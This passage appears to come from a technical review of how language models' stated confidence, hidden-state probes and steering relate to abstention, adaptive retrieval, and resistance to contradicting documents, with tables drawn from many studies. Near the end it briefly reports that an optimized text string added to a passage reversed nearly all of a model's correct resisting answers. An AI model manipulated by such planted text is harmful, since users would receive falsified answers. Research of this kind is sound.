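Kumaran's study of reported confidence gives a less flattering account of the stated number. As mentioned earlier, ratings predicted whether a model would later stand behind its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The finding also held in reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Across four benchmarks the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. (In these models, stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than the final token probabilities did, in 4 of 7 comparisons.)

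Confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. If the model withholds every answer rated below 0.75, the ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70.

Kumaran tries to determine whether the rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness or also contains a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. For each answer, Kumaran subtracted the part of the rating that calibrated token probability could account for, then tested what was left. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder predicted the later decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness with a median of 0.49, which is about chance. Kumaran concludes that the rating contains a readiness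 to commit, because noise should predict neither.

That doesn't follow if the model uses its noisy rating to decide. Both readings then have the same form:

$$v = z + e, \qquad \text{withhold the answer if } v < \tau$$

Here $v$ is the rating, $z$ is evidence about the truth, $\tau$ is a threshold and $e$ is everything else. Subtracting $z$ leaves $e$. Whether one calls $e$ noise or readiness, a low value makes the model more likely to withhold the answer but has no bearing on whether the answer is right. The test shows that part of the rating influences or accompanies the decision without tracking the truth, which is a good reason not to read stated confidence as a probability.

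This part also shows up in the hidden states, so it isn't just an accident of how the model words its rating. Right after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before any mention of withholding, a probe predicted whether it would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran also took the direction associated with high stated confidence, removed what it shared with the direction for token probability, and pushed the hidden state along what remained. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had less effect, but Gemma 4 already withheld few answers.

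These findings are compatible with the caching study, since the assessment at the line break could be this state. It is still unclear whether the state is a poor estimate of whether the answer is correct or serves another purpose. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the question the same would help distinguish the two, because an estimate of correctness should not change, while a readiness to commit should fall. Asking for the rating in many wordings would also help, because noise that arises in the rating itself should average out.

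Ashuach and colleagues used a probe on another model's hidden states as a control. The same control would show how much the assessment reflects only the plausibility that any model would assign to the answer.

### Whether models act on their confidence

The most direct test is in the GPT-4o paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Kumaran and colleagues had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one.

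GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than question difficulty was, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. But it got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, only 5.4 points higher than its first-round accuracy on all the questions. If it gave the same answers as in the first round, it had correctly answered about 337 of the 566 questions it later declined.

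To test for a causal effect, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for 25 questions with a large margin between the best answer and abstaining, and did the same for 25 questions with a small margin. They used the difference between the two averages as a confidence direction. On 500 other questions, they added this direction or its reverse, scaled to 1.5 to 6% of the hidden state's length. This was far less than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with features for unknown names.

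| Steering, averaged over layers 30 to 40 | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The direction clearly controls abstention, but it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. The figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers under high confidence were right, not much below the 59% for questions Gemma answered even under low confidence.

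A further analysis attributes 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because with greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when "5", the option to abstain, is more probable than every answer. The measured "shift of confidence" is the change in the gap between those probabilities, so it is bound to account for much of the effect. The steering direction also came from this gap, and may partly just make the model more or less likely to write "5". Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its directions came from hidden states recorded before the model had the option to abstain.

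The researchers also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, but didn't follow the instruction closely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any stated level below 80%. According to the fitted model, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated level of 46%.

Such levels matter because the best time to abstain depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ and abstaining scores 0, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

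$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

For $k = 3$, this threshold is 0.75. Most benchmarks set $k = 0$, so guessing always raises the expected score, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that this rewards confident guesses. When several frontier models faced extreme penalties in early 2026, they still almost never abstained, and their stated confidence didn't respond to the penalties either. Because their decisions didn't respond, stated confidence would have stayed the same whether it reflected the chance of being right or a readiness to commit, so this result doesn't show which one it measures.

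Llama 3.1 8B gives a starker example of a signal that doesn't determine what the model does. A linear probe on its hidden states at layer 15 separated 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as questions about the future or matters of opinion, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, while declining 27.4% of the answerable ones (641 of 2,337). Among the unanswerable questions, the probe scored the ones the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined.

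Much of the probe's success may come from differences in wording, since questions about the future or about opinions are phrased differently from trivia. Whether a question has an answer is also separate from whether the model has learned it. A small language model labelled the replies as answers or refusals, and only 15 were checked by hand.

The Llama result is compatible with the steering result because the experiments used different set-ups. Gemma had an explicit option to abstain, a prompt that encouraged caution, and a direction chosen for its link to abstaining. Small changes to such a set-up can greatly affect how often a model abstains. With the instruction about confidence levels that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at most levels, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because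 it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

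## Using closed-book measures to decide on retrieval and to predict how a model treats documents

If a confidence score reflects what a model has stored, it should help identify which questions need retrieval and predict how readily the model will change its answer when a document contradicts it. However, both the need for retrieval and the model's response to a contradicting document depend on much besides stored knowledge.

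### When looking something up pays

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. It takes time and compute, and irrelevant passages can mislead the model. Adaptive retrieval therefore retrieves documents for only some questions, usually those with a confidence score below a threshold.

Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer without documents, $r$ the chance with them, and $c$ the cost of a search, measured in right answers. Searching pays when

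$$r - p > c$$

The table uses invented questions and a cost of 0.05.

| Question | $p$ | $r$ | Gain after cost | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of an obscure film | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.35 | yes |
| Puzzle that combines four obscure facts | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | no |
| Capital of France | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.06 | no |

No threshold on $p$ gives the right decision for all three questions, because any threshold high enough to trigger a search for the first also triggers one for the second. A threshold works only if $r$ is about the same for every question. If $r$ were always 0.70, searching would be worthwhile whenever $p$ was below 0.65. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar condition, that retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds.

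Cases like the second row do occur. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets, with and without Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. On MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts, the model got only 10.6% right without passages, and a single search didn't help (10.0%). On TriviaQA, the passages lowered its accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%.

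### A perfect judge of knowledge would still search too often

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, compared several ways of deciding when to search. These are their results for LLaMA 2 7B on PopQA:

| Rule for searching | Accuracy | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.64% | 0% |
| Always | 29.55% | 100% |
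| Ask the model (better of two prompts) | 29.21% | 95.15% |
| Search if the entity is rare | 31.99% | 69.80% |
| Classifier on early vectors | 33.08% | 57.89% |
| Oracle | 37.62% | 75.36% |

The oracle searches for exactly the questions that the model gets wrong by itself, so it is equivalent to a perfect measure of closed-book correctness. Its accuracy implies that documents corrected wrong answers on about 13% of all questions and made correct answers wrong on about 8%. The oracle avoids the second kind of change, but it searches for 75% of all questions, so about five in six of its searches do not correct the answer.

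Huang and colleagues therefore trained their classifier to predict the benefit of a search. They had the model answer each training question with and without documents, and labelled the question as needing retrieval only if the answer with documents was better. The classifier's input is the average of the question's token vectors after the model's first layer. Searching for a random 58% of the questions would have given an accuracy of about 27.5%, so the classifier found questions for which documents helped. It also took 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 for asking the model. It was much less useful on TriviaQA, where it triggered a search for 92% of the questions and beat constant retrieval by only 0.3 points.

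This success is weak evidence that the classifier detects stored facts. After one layer, the model has barely begun to recall anything, and using vectors from later layers did not obviously help. The vectors do reflect how often the entities in a question occur in training text, and the rule based on rarity came within 1.1 points of the classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence with Phi-3.8B on TriviaQA. This score averages how strongly the model's internal states favor "yes" when it is asked whether it can answer a question. When the score exceeded a threshold, the model answered without retrieval. Otherwise, it received the web search results that come with the dataset. Some thresholds reduced retrieval without lowering accuracy, while others made answering faster but less accurate.

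Even a score that predicts correctness as weakly as this one can help avoid some searches, because skipping a search does no harm when the documents would not have changed the outcome. The baseline to beat is random skipping, which moves accuracy linearly from its value with constant retrieval to its value with none as more searches are skipped. The score needs no training, but choosing the threshold requires graded answers with and without documents.

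### Simple scores against purpose-built systems

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 27 general uncertainty scores, such as entropy and agreement between samples, with eight systems built for adaptive retrieval. The table gives the accuracy of the best method of each kind on each dataset, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best simple score | Best purpose-built system |
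|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 (0.81) | 0.496 (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 (0.96) | 0.298 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 (0.28) | 0.666 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 (0.98) | 0.456 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 (0.99) | 0.438 (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 (0.99) | 0.140 (3.63) |

The researchers conclude that simple scores do better than purpose-built systems on questions that need one fact (the first three datasets) and about as well on the rest, with much less computation. The results clearly support the claim about computation, since the simple scores in the main comparison needed at most two calls to the model per question, while DRAGIN, the most accurate purpose-built system on three of the datasets, needed four to six. The claim about accuracy is too strong, because the simple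 scores trailed by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

On every dataset except TriviaQA, the best simple score also triggered retrieval for 81 to 99% of the questions. It beat constant retrieval by 0.4 to 1.6 points, or two to eight questions out of 500, and was picked from 27 scores after the results were known. The only convincing success was on TriviaQA, where the best score triggered retrieval for 28% of the questions and did better than both never and always retrieving.

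A retrieval method can be accurate without identifying what the model already knows. DRAGIN, which searches when the model is unsure of a content word and also rewrites the search query, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. But its AUROC for predicting which questions the model could answer closed-book was about chance, at 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.72 and 0.68 for average token entropy. Better queries and repeated searches can apparently make up for poor decisions about when to search. Conversely, a perfect measure of what the model knows would look useless if the search engine returned bad passages.

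If a score saves searches without losing accuracy, it separates questions by whether documents help. To show that it measures stored knowledge, one would also have to show that it predicts closed-book correctness beyond what question difficulty and entity rarity predict.

Newer triggers still mostly estimate $p$ and leave out $r$. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) has the model write a short draft of $k$ tokens without documents. One version computes

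$$U = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} e^{-g_t/\beta}$$

where $g_t$ is the gap between the two highest logits at token $t$ and $\beta$ sets the scale. The system searches when $U$ is high. Like other averages over an answer, $U$ can hide what happens at the commitment step. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses the probability of the whole answer instead. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the accuracy of unaided answers fell steadily as the system let through more uncertain ones.

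*QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics on the training text instead of the model's internal signals. It searches if the question contains rare entities, or if the model's answer links two entities that never occur together in that text. This rule would miss associated hallucinations such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes separate probes for missing knowledge and for ambiguity or conflict, and only missing knowledge triggers a search.

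### Keeping an answer against a document

Suppose the model favours Honolulu and the prompt contains a document that gives Chicago. If commitment reflects stored knowledge, stronger commitment should make the model less likely to switch to Chicago.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) paired 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records with documents in which they had altered the answer. In all six subject areas, models adopted the document's answer more often when their closed-book answer had a lower token probability.

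Commitment offered limited protection against wrong documents. When the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, the six models adopted the document's answer in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. The abstract's figure of over 60% fits only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The document's plausibility also mattered. GPT-4o's closed-book answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, was 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document said 45 mg, but kept 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

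Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, express the contest as a formula. If the evidence proposes answer $v$ and the rival is $y$, then

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $q$ is the model's probability before the evidence, $p$ is its probability after, $\phi$ is the push from the evidence and $w$ is the weight of the earlier preference. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

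With $\phi = 3$ and only two cities, a model that favours Honolulu by 9 to 1 without the document gives Chicago a probability of 69% after reading it if $w = 1$, and 89% if $w = 0.4$. A model that favours Honolulu by 99 to 1 gives Chicago 17% if $w = 1$, but 76% if $w = 0.4$. Commitment still predicts resistance to the document when $w$ is low, but even a strongly committed model often switches to the document's answer.

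Kawada and Kellis studied reasoning tasks, so the weights may differ for recalled facts. They also found that, in problems with logical constraints, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases. In any test of this kind, therefore, adopting an answer doesn't show that a model was unable to reject it.

Even for an ideal reasoner, equal commitment doesn't imply equal resistance. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses an observer who estimates a coin's chance of heads. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, starting with no preference, the estimate is

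$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A commitment score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and neither does an estimate of a coin's probability of heads. If we add one head and one tail to the observed counts, 2 heads in 2 tosses and 14 heads in 18 tosses both give an estimate of 0.75. If ten tails follow, the first estimate falls to 3/14, or 0.21, and the second only to 15/30, or 0.50. Measuring how strongly a model resists documents that contradict its answer could in principle reveal the amount of evidence, which is a reason to do it even though the commitment score already predicts correctness.

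### How the conflict is staged

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how often models keep their own answer when a document contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that they set up the conflict in different ways. Its experiments used 450 PopQA questions and one-sentence false documents such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." In the first set-up, the model gets only the document and the question. In the second, it answers first and gets the document in the next turn. In the third, the prompt states which source to use.

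The study's main predictor, called parametric certainty, is the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and doesn't use the model's probabilities or hidden states. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer for the least and most viewed thirds of subjects. The last column covers 100 questions where the model was told to use its own knowledge.

| Model | Document alone, least / most viewed | After answering first, least / most viewed | Told to use own knowledge |
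|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

When the models saw only the document, the subject's popularity made little difference, except for Llama. When they had answered first, they resisted the false answer more for popular subjects. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of adopting it by 31 to 40%, though Gemini's trend did not hold in every check. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 95% as the rate for well-known facts, but its table has 71%.) This resistance apparently requires the model to have given its answer in an earlier turn, since GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time when the prompt merely told it what it had answered.

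At least two factors besides how firmly the model stored the fact could explain the trend. The analysis doesn't control for whether the first answer was right. In the version where the prompt restates the answer, Llama gave up 83% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones. The other models showed no significant difference. False statements about famous subjects can also be easier to recognize as absurd. One document named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living US senator. Leaving out the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document alone weakened its trend but did not remove it.

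Jeripity Venkata also separates strength (how often a fact appeared in the model's training data) from uniqueness (whether the fact has one settled version). The paper estimates strength from page views and uniqueness from a low number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry. The two measures were uncorrelated ($r = -0.002$), and only page views predicted resistance.

This is probably because edit counts don't measure uniqueness here. Most of the questions concern things like a film's director, which doesn't change, so the edits reflect the habits of Wikidata's editors. The count also covers the whole entry, not just the fact in question. The result therefore shows only that two public statistics are unrelated in this sample, not that strength and uniqueness are independent inside a model. Earlier work on facts that change over time found that uniqueness was the better predictor.

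Task wording had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five adopted the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rates fell by 29 to 94 percentage points, to between 6 and 71%. By comparison, popularity changed the rates by 2 to 31 points when the models had answered first. Popularity still mattered under the second wording. Llama's rate, for example, fell from 56% for the least viewed subjects to 27% for the most viewed.

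When a model follows a document, that is almost no evidence that the fact is missing from its weights, because a different instruction can bring the stored answer back. Resisting the document is better evidence that the model has stored an answer. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus kept its own answer in 59% of cases when it was right and the document was wrong, but in only 4% of cases when it was wrong and the document was right. Some of that difference must arise because the altered documents were implausible, and the 4% shows that a model can also keep a false answer.

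A model's resistance to a contradicting passage can also vary for the same fact. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes resistance as strongest when a passage contradicts something the model knows correctly. Yet adding an optimized string of text to the passage reversed nearly all the resisting answers on a benchmark of false passages. A score that predicts resistance under one prompt may therefore fail under another, even with the same weights.

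### Feed-forward layers and departures from the document

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, looked for signs of this contest inside LLaMA3-8B. For each feed-forward layer, they computed the share of its $d$ neurons with a positive activation $a$, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a response:

$$R^{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{1}\left[a_{ij}^{\ell} > 0\right]$$

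In layers 20 to 29, this share was higher for responses that contradicted an accurate passage than for responses that agreed with it. The share is a cruder measure than PKS because it counts active neurons without measuring how they change the output.

The labels also make the result harder to interpret. The researchers asked the model each question five times without a passage, kept the answer if it came up at least three times, and had two other models judge whether it contradicted the passage. Because the passages were accurate, most of the contradicting answers were errors the model made consistently in the closed-book setting. The extra activity might therefore accompany false recall in general, even when there is no document to ignore.

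The intervention gives some causal evidence. Zeroing the output of the eight layers with the largest differences made the contradicting answers less probable, and amplifying that output by a quarter made those answers more probable. The researchers then gave the model accurate passages that contradicted its usual answers and counted how often its response matched the passage and how often it matched the usual answer. Some versions were also fine-tuned with a reward for using the passage.

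| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Matches the passage | Matches the closed-book answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| Both, with random layers suppressed | 67.7% | 7.2% |

Adding suppression to fine-tuning lowered the matches with the closed-book answer by only 0.8 points. Other measurements in the paper are hard to reconcile with the impression that suppression alone works nearly as well as the combination. With the passage in the prompt, suppression raised the model's perplexity on the right answer from 7 to 47, meaning that the model gave that answer a much lower probability. The similarity between its responses and the passage's answer also fell, from 0.81 to 0.63. Suppression, which switches off a quarter of the feed-forward layers, may therefore have impaired the model's use of the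 passage as well as its recall, so these layers can't be treated as a store of facts that can be switched off separately.

The study also tests whether a model more committed to its closed-book answer is more likely to resist the passage. When the model had given an answer in only one of five closed-book attempts, it repeated that answer in about 3% of cases with the passage present. The more consistent the answer had been, the more often the model repeated it and the less often it followed the passage. Part of this trend is automatic, because a model that gives five different answers to a question would seldom repeat any one of them even without a passage. A fairer test would measure how much the passage lowers each answer's frequency from its closed-book level.
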